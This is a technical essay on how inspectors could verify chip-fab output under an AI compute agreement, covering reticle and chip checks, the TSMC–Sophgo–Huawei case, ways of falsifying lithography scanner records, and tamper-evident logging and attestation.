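The quickest check is to look at the reticle. The pattern on a standard reticle is four times as long and wide as on the wafer, so the imaginary phone chip covers 40 by 42 millimetres, and an inspector could probably count the dies without a microscope. That would be enough to tell six phone chips from one large processor without revealing the circuits, but not to tell a large AI processor from a large server processor.

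To confirm which product a plate is for, the verifier needs to compare the plate with the chip's design. Mask shops already have machines that check for defects by scanning a finished plate and comparing it with a data file. The file must be the corrected one, because optical proximity correction makes the pattern on the plate differ from the designer's drawing. The verifier would also have to confirm that the corrected file came from the approved design, by rerunning the correction or simulating what the plate will print. After that, the verifier could record the plate's tiny errors in pattern placement and measure them again on later visits to check that it is the same plate, since a substitute should have different errors even if it has the same design.

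Comparing a sample chip with the design avoids handling the reticles. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs them and checks them against the drawing. The number of samples depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to catch. If a fraction f of the wafers carries the wrong product, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a third of the example fab's wafers carry something other than the declared product, eight samples give a 96 per cent chance of finding one. If the share is 5 per cent, the verifier needs 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance, and if it is 1 per cent, 299. The inspector has to sample from all the wafers, including any the fab would prefer to hide, and so should choose them from the log and then ask to see them.

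Either comparison requires the design, but the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts can forbid foundries to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file may not make the chip's performance clear anyway. By contrast, the Bureau calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry". An outside verifier has less information than the foundry, but could check the node almost as well with recipes and a few sample chips.

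### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

A chip can match its approved design even if the design belongs to someone other than the customer who submitted it. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions, Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. According to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, Huawei then reportedly gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, and Sophgo passed them to TSMC as its own.

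In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had made these dies in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei* notes that earlier reports had credited the chip to SMIC, so the teardown corrected a mistake about who made it. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei. TSMC also told Washington and Taipei that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, according to the Taipei Times (2025) account of its annual report. The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

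US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI* puts the number at nearly three million. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China valued the wafers at roughly $500 million.

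These figures are fairly consistent. About 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so at an assumed yield of 60 per cent, two million working dies would take about 42,000 wafers and three million about 62,500. That implies a price of $8,000 to $12,000 a wafer, which is plausible for a 7 nm-class process. Patel and colleagues, writing in the month of the discovery, had estimated Huawei's supply from TSMC at only thousands of wafers.

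TSMC's scanner records, sorted by reticle, could have settled how many wafers it made for this customer, and would have given the dates and the node. At more than 80 lithography steps per wafer, the smaller estimate implies over three million exposure passes. The field layout and a look at the plates would have shown one very large die per field, which might have seemed odd for a customer with ties to cryptocurrency mining. The log could have been accurate and complete, and a sample chip would have matched the design on file.

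None of this would have pointed to Huawei. TSMC's archive offered a better chance of detecting the link than the logs did. Before the ban, TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, and Sophgo's chip closely resembled it. Comparing the new reticles with the older ones might have revealed the resemblance before production began, if TSMC's contract with Sophgo allowed it. TSMC told reporters that it had alerted the US authorities promptly after receiving an order for a chip that looked like Huawei's processor, but by then it had made a great many of the dies. An international verifier could keep a library of known AI chip designs for the same purpose, though designers would be reluctant to contribute.

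In response, the United States stopped relying on customers to say what their chips are. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that any processor made at 16 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. Initially, it could overcome this presumption only if the government trusted the designer, or if either the foundry or an approved packaging company stated that the finished package was below the transistor threshold. For some designers, the foundry must also report each quarter who designed the chips, which models it sold and how many. A verifier could compare reports like these with wafer counts for each reticle.

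In August 2026 TSMC still faced a potential penalty, which press reports had put at $1 billion or more, and the committee's chairman was asking the government to confirm that the foundry rule applied. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can clear chips from designers that the government hasn't vetted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below until the customers get US licences, which will leave Chinese designers mostly with 28 nm and 40 nm processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs as new US rules close manufacturing* (2026).

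That boundary suits scanner records because the finest wires on a 28 nm chip need one DUV exposure and those on a 16 nm chip need two. A verifier could look for split layers without knowing what the chip does. But a boundary based on the node also covers chips unrelated to AI. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the November rule restricts an exemption for chips shown not to be for AI, and that phone chips are likely to need licences as a result. An agreement that capped wafers by node would also cover phone chips, so the parties would have to set the cap high enough to allow for the world's supply of them.

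## How scanner records can be falsified and how that shows

Counting wafers and identifying chips both depend on records that the fab keeps and could falsify. The table groups the main methods of falsification by what they hide.

| Deception | What it hides | Who could do it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving wafers out | Part of the output | Fab IT staff who control what the host reports | Scanner time, light and materials that the declared wafers don't explain |
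| Relabelling products | What the fab made | Staff who assign barcodes and product names; operators, for a few wafers | Settings or sample chips that don't fit the label |
| Replaying old data | What a scanner is doing now | Fab IT staff for stored files; someone with access to the maker's software for live data | Exact repeats, or signs of a machine's earlier condition |
| Editing logs afterwards | Past output or products | Administrators of the archive | Disagreement with earlier copies |
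| Feeding false inputs to honest software | Anything the affected sensors measure | An insider at the scanner's maker, or a state agency | Disagreement with instruments outside the scanner |
| Using an undeclared machine | Whole production steps | Managers or a state, without touching any data | Wafers that seem to skip layers, and unexplained purchases |

Operators have the least access. An operator could replace a wafer with an undeclared one or run product wafers as tests, but the scanner would still log each pass. IT staff can do much more because they run the host and the archive. Cryptographic protection works best against later editing, since a signature made at the time of recording won't match a file that someone has changed. It doesn't protect against false inputs, because unaltered software would sign the false readings too.

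Deleting wafers from the logs leaves gaps between entries that the fab has to explain. Suppose the example fab deletes every third pass. Its scanners took a new wafer every 28.8 seconds, but the remaining entries are 43.2 seconds apart on average. The fab could attribute the difference to idle periods, breakdowns or slower exposures, but each of these normally leaves entries of its own. *Feasibility Study for automatic regression analysis of Lithography Machine* (Kumar, 2025) uses ASML data that record how long each wafer spent in every major step and its sub-steps. A forger who made the exposures look slower would have to adjust all of these times so that they still added up. Software updates can also change the times when nothing has been falsified, so a verifier would need the update history.

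Kumar filled in some missing values with the average for the other wafers. This is ordinary practice in data analysis, but it means a cleaned data set can contain values that were never measured even when nobody is cheating, so a verifier should ask for the raw files.

Anyone who invents a breakdown in a scanner's log must also invent the recovery that followed. Fluxicon's *Process Mining Machine Recoveries to Reduce Downtime* (2020) summarises a talk by Freerk Jilderda of ASML, whose team compared machine logs with the company's 140-step procedure for restarting a scanner after repairs or maintenance. The team found that real recoveries included steps that weren't in the procedure. A log in which every recovery followed the procedure exactly might therefore be more suspicious than one with extra steps.

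### Replayed readings at Natanz

The best-documented case of replayed instrument data comes from Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Malicious software called Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how Stuxnet worked from its code and from what was known of the plant.

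The earlier of two versions of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let gas pressure build up in the centrifuges. The plant's control program kept running on these false inputs, so the operators' screens and the automatic alarms showed nothing unusual.

The later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges without replaying recorded readings. It suspended the control program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so the frozen values looked right. Langner thinks staff could have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

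Iranian officials later said that their own experts had caught the attack, but it became public through a discovery made elsewhere, partly by luck. In 2007 someone submitted code from the earlier version to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus firm, came across the later version, which was much more conspicuous because it could spread by itself. The later version still contained the earlier attack in dormant form.

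There was also physical evidence. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from international inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one, since centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, so total production alone would have shown no sign of trouble.

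Sensor readings contain noise, so a 21-second stretch should never repeat exactly. A program that searched stored readings for repeats would probably have caught the loop quickly. A fab would be harder to catch because it has years of old scanner data to draw on and doesn't have to break into its own machines. But old data reflect the scanner's condition when they were recorded, before later wear and servicing.

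### Light, electricity and materials

Exposing a wafer uses up light, electricity and materials whether or not the wafer appears in the log.

The lasers in DUV scanners wear out with use, and laser makers measure the wear in pulses. Cymer (2017), a laser maker owned by ASML, reported that its immersion lasers needed a service every 30 billion pulses, which busy fabs reached in seven or eight months, at about 130 million pulses a day. A busy fab that hid a third of its passes would still need the service after seven or eight months, but its declared output would imply a gap of more than eleven months.

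Cymer was then extending the service interval to 40 billion pulses. With the new parts, the same fab would need service about every ten months, and a verifier who didn't know about the upgrade could easily miss the hidden third. Lifetimes also vary from part to part. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* reports an increase from 60 to 70 billion pulses for a laser's chamber, and from 60 to 110 billion for the module that narrows its wavelength range. The verifier would therefore need each laser's model and parts history.

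The pulse check also depends on the fab reporting its dose truthfully. If the fab overstated the dose by 50%, it could report only two-thirds of its wafers and still appear to account for all the light. To test the declared dose, an inspector could ask the fab to expose a wafer at that dose with its usual resist, then check whether the lines are the right width.

ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* puts the NXE:3800E's electricity use at 5.5 kilowatt-hours per pass in 2025, down from 5.9 the year before. At that rate, each scanner in the example fab would use about 6 gigawatt-hours a year. Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter* cites an estimate of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year for one EUV scanner. The two figures are compatible if the higher one describes a scanner that runs almost nonstop, since 10.2 gigawatt-hours would power about 5,080 passes a day, just below the 3800E's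 maximum of 5,280.

An EUV scanner's pumps, cooling and laser probably draw a lot of power even when it isn't exposing wafers, so if its output fell, its power use would fall proportionally less. That makes electricity better evidence that a scanner is running than of how many wafers it exposes. The fab's main meter is of little use for either purpose, because EUV accounts for only 10 per cent of a fab's electricity, according to Bits&Chips, and one scanner out of ten would use about 1 per cent. The verifier would need separate meters on the scanners and some assurance that no other power lines supplied them.

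Blank wafers are easier to count. The example fab needs 547,500 a year for its finished output alone. If it declared only two-thirds of that output, it would have to explain 182,500 extra wafers, or 7,300 full lots. The fab could have stockpiled those wafers before the agreement began or bought them through another company, so the verifier should check the suppliers' sales as well as the fab's purchases.

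Resist use is a weaker check because a fab could change how much resist it wastes. At one millilitre per coating, the example fab would use 30 litres of EUV resist a day. The track spins each wafer to spread the resist, and perhaps 70 to 90 per cent is wasted, Chris Mack of the software company Fractilia says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency*. A fab that cut its waste from 90 to 70 per cent could coat three times as many wafers with the same amount.

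None of these quantities reveals a relabelled product, unless the two products need noticeably different doses or numbers of exposures.

### Records from neighbouring machines

The track is the closest check on a scanner because it handles the same wafers. Its counts should match the scanner's after the verifier allows for rejected and reworked wafers. The most advanced tracks can process 300 wafers an hour, according to Semiconductor Engineering, while the example fab's scanners average 125. Such a track could coat wafers for both its declared scanner and an undeclared one, but its log would then show more wafers coated than the declared scanner exposed.

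Etching and deposition machines also record wafer counts, usually in formats set by other manufacturers. Overlay tools measure too few wafers to provide a total, but any wafer in their records should also appear in the scanner's records.

The records of different machines are related in more than their counts. *Machine learning modeling using process context and exposure data for overlay prediction* (Wang, Brinster et al., 2022) describes predicting overlay for every wafer from data that scanners and other equipment recorded at earlier steps. If one machine's data help to predict another's results, a forger who invents either set without matching it to the other risks detection.

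### Fingerprints of machines and reticles

Many scanners have two chucks to hold wafers. IBM's patent *Alignment method for semiconductor processing* explains that each scanner and chuck shifts the printed pattern slightly in its own way, which engineers call a fingerprint. Fabs typically record the scanner and chuck used for each wafer. *A new development algorithm to optimize scanner alignment sampling* (Chiu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the differences still cause trouble in leading-edge fabs because tying wafers to particular chucks slows production.

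A verifier could use these fingerprints to look for deleted records. Wafers normally alternate between the chucks, so two neighbours with the same chuck's fingerprint may mean that someone deleted the record of the wafer between them. Overlay measurements from a separate tool should also match the fingerprint of the chuck named in the log. According to IBM, maintenance changes a chuck's fingerprint, so data replayed from before a service would show the old one. If an undeclared scanner printed a layer, its fingerprint might not match any declared machine's, and the verifier could learn that the scanner existed without finding it.

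Fabs measure fingerprints to correct for them, though, so only small traces remain on the wafer. A new wafer table can also change the fingerprint, and ASML may not know about the new table, as in Nijenhuis's cases.

Heat also leaves a distinctive trace by distorting the reticle. *Reticle heating feed-forward control (RHC2) on NXT:1980Di immersion scanner* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2017) describes how one of ASML's DUV scanners corrects for this. The scanner actively cools the reticle, measures the remaining distortion wafer by wafer from marks around the edge of the pattern, and adjusts the optics to compensate. The distortion depends on the reticle, the amount of light and the sequence of exposures.

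If the log shows a long rest before a lot, but the reticle is already distorted as if warm, the scanner was probably using it during the supposed rest. Deleting the records of ten wafers from the middle of a lot could leave a jump in the distortion. A relabelled reticle might warm up at the wrong rate for the product in the log. Lenses also heat up and drift, then recover over time.

A forger would find it hard to guess such drifts but might be able to calculate them. Kim and colleagues use models that predict a reticle's distortion from the exposure sequence, so that the scanner can correct it while exposing a wafer. A forger could use the same models to produce a convincing drift for exposures that never happened.

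### What software can learn from honest records

Two research projects show that scanner data contain patterns that software can learn. In one, Emil Schmitt-Weaver, an engineer at ASML, developed a neural network to predict a wafer's overlay from its alignment data. Most chipmakers measure overlay on only six wafers in a lot of 25, according to MathWorks, and the network was meant to predict it for the rest. Schmitt-Weaver trained it on one group of wafers for which he had both kinds of data, then checked its predictions for another group against measurements from YieldStar, ASML's separate overlay tool.

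Theeuwes, Kubis and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual overlay metrology for fault detection supported with integrated metrology*, applied the method to production data from the memory maker SK hynix. With it, a fab could measure a few wafers in a lot, predict the overlay of the rest, and check any with unusual predictions more closely.

A verifier could use the alignment data to predict overlay for wafers that a separate tool has already measured. If the fab had invented the data, the predictions should match the measurements poorly. MathWorks gives no error figure, so it is unclear how poor the match would have to be to suggest falsification.

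The other result, from Shi's Delft thesis, concerns the order of events. The logs came from DevBench, a simulated scanner on which ASML tests its software, not from machines in a fab. Shi had about 500 logs, including 29 from failed tests. They averaged 60,000 events each, with 664 types of event in all. After filtering out repetitive and irrelevant entries, Shi trained a neural network on logs of successful tests to predict each event from the sixty or so before it. The best version was right 95.9 per cent of the time.

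Shi then flagged events that the network had given a very low probability. Four of the failed logs were too short to use. In the other 25, the method flagged about ten events per log, and an ASML expert judged 73 per cent of them relevant to the failure. In successful logs it flagged about one event in 10,000. If that rate held in a real fab, a scanner with 57,000 events a day would produce about six false alarms a day, and the example fab's ten scanners would produce more than 20,000 a year.

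Neither group tested its method against a forger. Shi's method has an obvious weakness because it ignores timestamps. Someone could delete every event for a wafer lot, and the remaining events might still follow one another in a normal order.

The same models might help a forger. The overlay network could supply plausible values for wafers that don't exist, and a network that predicts the next event can also write a log one event at a time. A verifier may want to keep its detection models secret, since a forger with a copy could use it to test false records before submitting them.

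### How many people would have to take part

Relabelling needs the fewest people, possibly only one, to put the wrong barcode on a reticle and keep the matching entry in the host. The pass counts, purchases and electricity use would all match the declaration, because its quantities are true. Inspecting reticles and sampling chips would therefore be better ways to catch relabelling than comparing records.

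A few IT staff could remove wafers from one report or rewrite an old log, but an unaltered copy could reveal the change. Hiding wafers from every check is much harder. To hide a third of its wafers, the example fab would have to conceal 10,000 EUV passes a day. Most of those passes also have matching entries for coating, developing and etching, so there would be too many records to alter by hand.

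In an automated fab, a few programmers might be enough to make the host drop the hidden lots from everything it stores. They would still have to deal with the files on each machine, any copies its maker had downloaded, and the outside engineers who service it. Many employees could also notice the extra wafers without handling any records.

Feeding false inputs to unaltered software takes few people, but they must be very skilled. Langner considers the pressure attack at Natanz so elaborate that a small change in the plant's configuration could have made it fail. A scanner's software changes too, and each update could break the deception. Using an undeclared scanner requires less technical skill but more people, because somebody has to install it, run it and find spare parts.

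A state could order everyone in a fab, and the fab's domestic suppliers, to help falsify the records. The most valuable evidence would then be records outside the state's control, such as foreign companies' sales records for blank wafers, resist and laser parts. Those records will cover less of the fab's production as the country learns to make these supplies itself.

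## Making scanner records tamper-evident

A fab can edit an old scanner log with ordinary tools, and if nobody outside the fab kept a copy, the edited file looks as authentic as the original. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, though it can't prevent them. Engineers call a record with this protection tamper-evident. The techniques are decades old and need little computing power. It is harder to decide who should hold the signing keys and where in the fab the records should be signed.

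### Chaining the records together

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash.

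A toy example with three lots starts with a hash of 100. To get each lot's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 37, add the number of wafers in the lot, and keep the last three digits.

| Lot | Wafers | Hash | Wafers after an edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 725 | 25 | 725 |
| 2 | 24 | 849 | 16 | 841 |
| 3 | 25 | 438 | 25 | 142 |

Someone has changed the second lot's record from 24 wafers to 16. The third lot's record is unchanged, but its hash is different, so anyone who kept the original hash, 438, can tell that an earlier record was altered. The hash rule in this example is so simple that the forger could restore 438 by changing the third lot's wafer count to 321. With a real hash function, the forger would have no practical way to find such a change.

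A forger who edits a hash-chained log can also recalculate every hash after the edit, which leaves the chain as consistent as the original. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey proposed a way to stop this in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The machine uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of it and erases the old key. Someone who takes over the machine in June finds June's key but can't work backwards to March's, which they would need to forge the codes on March's entries.

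This method protects only the entries that the machine wrote before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. In a mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey's caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". A fab controls its scanners from the day they arrive, so the method protects well against a fab that decides to cheat later, but much less well against one that planned to cheat from the start.

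The scheme has another drawback for a treaty. The trusted machine that checks the log holds the first key and can calculate all the later ones from it, so a verifier running that machine could forge entries too. A fab caught cheating would argue that the verifier could have forged the evidence.

Schneier and Kelsey also describe cross-linking, in which each machine records the others' latest hashes in its own log. If the example fab's ten scanners did this every hour, a forger who changed one log would have to rebuild the other nine. Linking the scanners to coating and etching machines from other manufacturers would make forgery even harder.

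### Checking one record without the rest

To check one old entry in a chain, a verifier needs every entry between it and a hash that the verifier trusts. In their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach write that this might take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, while their own design needs 3 kilobytes. Their design uses a Merkle tree, in which the computer hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains.

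Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard for public logs of website security certificates, work through a tree with seven entries. If the entries were seven lots, a verifier could check the fourth with its record and only three hashes:

1. Hash the fourth lot's record, and combine the result with the third lot's hash.
2. Combine that with the hash that covers lots 1 and 2.
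3. Combine that with the hash that covers lots 5 to 7, and compare the answer with the root.

If the two match, the fourth lot is in the log exactly as shown. For the example fab's 10.95 million passes a year, each check would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and the verifier would see no other customer's records.

The tree also makes it easy to check that the fab has only added records to the log, not changed or removed any. Suppose the verifier has the root for the first four lots. When the log reaches seven, the fab supplies one hash covering lots 5 to 7. If combining it with the old root gives the new root, the first four records haven't changed.

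Neither proof can show that every wafer is in the log. But an inspector could pick wafers at the etching machines and ask the fab to prove that the log contains their exposures. As with sample chips, if the log left out a third of the wafers, eight random picks would very probably include at least one of them. Somebody has to do these checks regularly, because a log is tamper-evident only if auditors examine it, as Crosby and Wallach write. They also accept that whoever submits the entries could submit garbage.

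Computing power isn't an obstacle. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the example fab's 2.4 million field exposures a day average about 28 a second. The design lets the log's keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. This would suit fabs, which have to clear bulky files off their machines anyway.

### Signatures and counters

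A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a record without being able to forge the approval. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key. A security chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in most modern PCs, can hold the private key and sign with it without releasing it.

The chip needs to sign only the latest root, since that fixes everything beneath it. One signature per lot would mean 120 a day on each of the example fab's scanners. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed status report from a separate security chip. At that speed, the signing would take about a minute a day. But the chip signs whatever the computer sends it, so a signature on its own shows which chip signed the record and little else.

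Signatures don't stop a fab from turning back the clock on a whole computer. Suppose the fab copies a scanner computer's disk on Monday night, after lot 4,000. The scanner processes 120 lots on Tuesday, and then the fab restores Monday's disk. Wednesday's first lot joins the chain directly after lot 4,000, with a correct hash and a genuine signature. A counter that can't run backwards would expose this. If the chip adds one with each signature and includes the total, Wednesday's first lot is number 4,121 and the fab has to explain where the other 120 went. (The counter is no help if the fab disconnects the chip on Tuesday, because then it doesn't count anything.)

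Counters are not always dependable. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, studied the counters that many PCs use to protect the stored state of their security functions. With physical access and cheap equipment, they restored old states without the computer detecting it. This reset the limit on wrong guesses, so they could find a four-digit Windows PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days. None of the companies they informed has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft now recommends longer PINs.

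The weakness arises because these PCs keep the protected state in a memory chip outside the processor. A separate security chip avoids this attack because it has its own internal memory, but its wiring to the rest of the computer is exposed. A fab's engineers would have the access needed to attack either the memory chip or the wiring.

### Fixing the time and leaving a copy outside

A fab controls its scanner's clock, so the logged times prove very little. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains how to show that a record was made between two times. Including something that nobody could have predicted before a certain time shows that the record was made after that time. Using the record to cause an event that other people can observe shows that it was made before the event.

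In the example fab, the verifier could send each scanner a random number at 6 a.m. to enter as the day's first record. At 6 p.m. the fab would send out the latest hash. Every record chained between the two must have been written in those twelve hours. An outside time-stamping service could sign the evening hash along with the time, so that nobody has to trust the fab about when it sent the hash. This would not show when the exposures took place, because the fab could still enter invented ones during the day.

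The evening hash also protects against a recalculated chain. Once outsiders hold 438, a forger can't use a chain that ends in 142. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily hash in a newspaper, because libraries would keep copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used this idea since 1995, with its hashes appearing in the New York Times. A daily deposit from the example fab would need only 32 bytes and would reveal nothing useful about the wafers. A verifier would need further cryptography to check facts about records it can't see.

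The depositary has to be independent of the fab. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, criticises an Amazon cloud logging service because its integrity checks assume that Amazon is trustworthy, and so fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. There should also be several depositaries, and they should compare their records. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, each with valid proofs.

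The fab can still rewrite any records made since its last deposit. That covers up to 30,000 passes with daily deposits and about 1,250 with hourly ones. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes how smart devices that send their logs in batches can protect the records made between batches. The device starts a new chain from a random number, sends that number to the log's keeper, and erases its own copy. Someone who seizes the device before the next batch then can't rebuild the chain from the start.

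Hash functions and signatures might also become insecure while an agreement is still in force. Bayer and colleagues recommend time-stamping each record again with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. The new stamp has to cover both the record and its old certificate. They acknowledge that an earlier paper by two of them wrongly suggested stamping only the certificate.

### What remote attestation can establish

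If the signing chip accepts anything the scanner's computer sends, the verifier needs to know what program that computer is running. Remote attestation can provide this information. When the computer starts, it hashes the program before running it and stores the hash in protected hardware. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs that number and the hash together. The verifier then checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate and the hash against a list of approved programs. A program altered to omit every third lot from the records would have a different hash and fail the check.

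The main limit of attestation is that it identifies the program that signed a record but doesn't verify that the program's inputs were true. Approved software will still sign a record that contains a swapped reticle barcode, a false lot name or a fake sensor signal.

Attestation can also miss changes to the program itself. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in computer games, notes that a check made when a program loads can't detect code injected into its memory afterwards.

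Verifiers also have difficulty telling which machine is answering them. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. A fab could exploit a similar weakness by keeping one properly configured computer to answer the verifier while another ran the scanner.

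Sakurai proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, which adds only a few milliseconds to the check. A verifier could issue one for each scanner's signer at installation, which would expose a substitute machine. However, Sakurai's design assumes that attackers have no physical access to the organisation's computers, and a fab's own staff could reach the signers.

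Physical access has become a serious problem for server processors that support attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign any report they liked. Intel has indicated that a processor software update can't fix the weakness. AMD's response to the same research, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), states that the company plans no mitigations because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks.

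A newer attack, DDRop, makes a processor accept old data as current, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On Intel machines, the researchers also changed the stored measurement of a program, so that an untrusted system could pass as a trusted one. Their device costs under $200 to build. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software and needs no physical access. It undermines trust in the firmware version reported by one generation of AMD server processors.

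AMD's position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose data sits in a guarded building, but under an AI agreement, the people guarding the building are the ones being inspected. The chip that signs a scanner's records could be much simpler than a server processor, with fewer places to attack, but a verifier still shouldn't assume that any chip will protect its key from a determined government.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for checking AI agreements should be designed to reveal tampering, the approach nuclear inspectors take, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. For a scanner, that could mean a sealed device that signs the scanner's records. Inspectors would check the seals and sometimes take a randomly chosen device to a laboratory for examination.

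### Where to put the signer

Signing the records inside the scanner's own software would be the most accurate option. The software could sign the dose and focus for every field, along with errors and reticle changes, before the fab's IT staff could touch them. But ASML, Nikon and Canon would each have to write and test the code for every generation of their machines, and a bug could stop scanners in many fabs at once. ASML would probably also certify the keys, and a government worried about the reported remote shut-off might refuse to accept this arrangement.

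A box on the line between the scanner and the host would need much less from ASML. It could copy the messages, including wafer arrivals and completed jobs, then hash and sign them. If it only reads the messages, a failure in the box doesn't stop production. But it would record only the events that the fab had configured the scanner to report, and usually nothing about individual fields. An operator can also take a scanner offline, and then both the host and the box get hardly any messages.

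The messages on that line are also easy to fake. PDF Solutions, which sells a more secure connection, says GEM and Equipment Data Acquisition were never built with security in mind. A program imitating a scanner could send the box a plausible day of records, and the box would sign them.

The verifier could use its own separate sensor to measure something physical, such as the number of wafers the track passes to the scanner or the scanner's electricity use. The sensor would need no help from ASML and wouldn't depend on the fab's labels, but it couldn't identify a reticle or a recipe. Fabs would worry about dust, vibration and an inspector's camera near their machines, so the sensor would have to sit outside the scanner and record as little as possible.

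| Place | Accuracy | Risk to production | Cooperation needed | Likely key holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's software | Highest; individual fields | A bug could stop the machine | Scanner maker and fab | Scanner maker |
| Line to the host | Wafers and lots, as the fab has configured them | Low if the box only listens | Fab | Fab and verifier jointly |
| Verifier's sensor | Passes only, no products | Low outside the machine | Fab | Verifier |

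The line box and the sensor would work well together. If the sensor counts 3,000 wafers a day at one of the example fab's scanners but the signed messages account for only 2,000, the verifier knows which machine to ask about. Signing inside the scanner could come later, on new models, where ASML can test the signing before the machine ships.

If only one party holds a signing key, that party can forge records with it. The fab and the verifier could each supply a signing chip for the line box and accept only records with both signatures. Neither could then forge a record alone, although the fab could still send both chips the same false messages.

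### Adding protection to old scanners

Many of the scanners an agreement would cover are far older than these ideas about attestation. An auction sheet for one used ASML machine lists a Sun UltraSPARC workstation with a 2.1-gigabyte disk, a 10-megabit network connection and a tape drive for backups. One sheet doesn't show how common such computers are, but ASML says that 95 per cent of its systems from the last 30 years are still in use, so there are probably many.

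Such a computer could manage the hashing, since even a busy modern scanner's 57,000 events a day average less than one a second. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) covers Merkle-tree logging on small devices with little memory and rejects blockchains for them because a blockchain needs a network of several machines.

A workstation of that age has no security chip to hold a key or measure the software. Adding one would mean modifying an old operating system that few people still know well, on a machine the fab needs every day. Some owners bought their scanners second-hand and may have no support contract with the maker.

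An external box avoids these problems. The sheet also lists an option for downloading jobs from a host over SECS, so the scanner has a line that the box could monitor. The box can't verify the workstation's software, and its signature would show only that particular messages crossed the line at a particular time. But it would be easy to replace. Ansari notes that cryptography built into hardware can't be updated if its method becomes obsolete, which is a good reason not to build the signer permanently into a machine that may run for 30 years.

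Fabs that use secureWISE, which connects over 300 fabs according to PDF Solutions, have an even simpler option. The server already handles the log files that ASML downloads, so it could hash each file and deposit the hash. The example fab would produce ten hashes a day. These would reveal any changes staff made to a file after the daily transfer, but not before it.

### What the SEMI security standards cover

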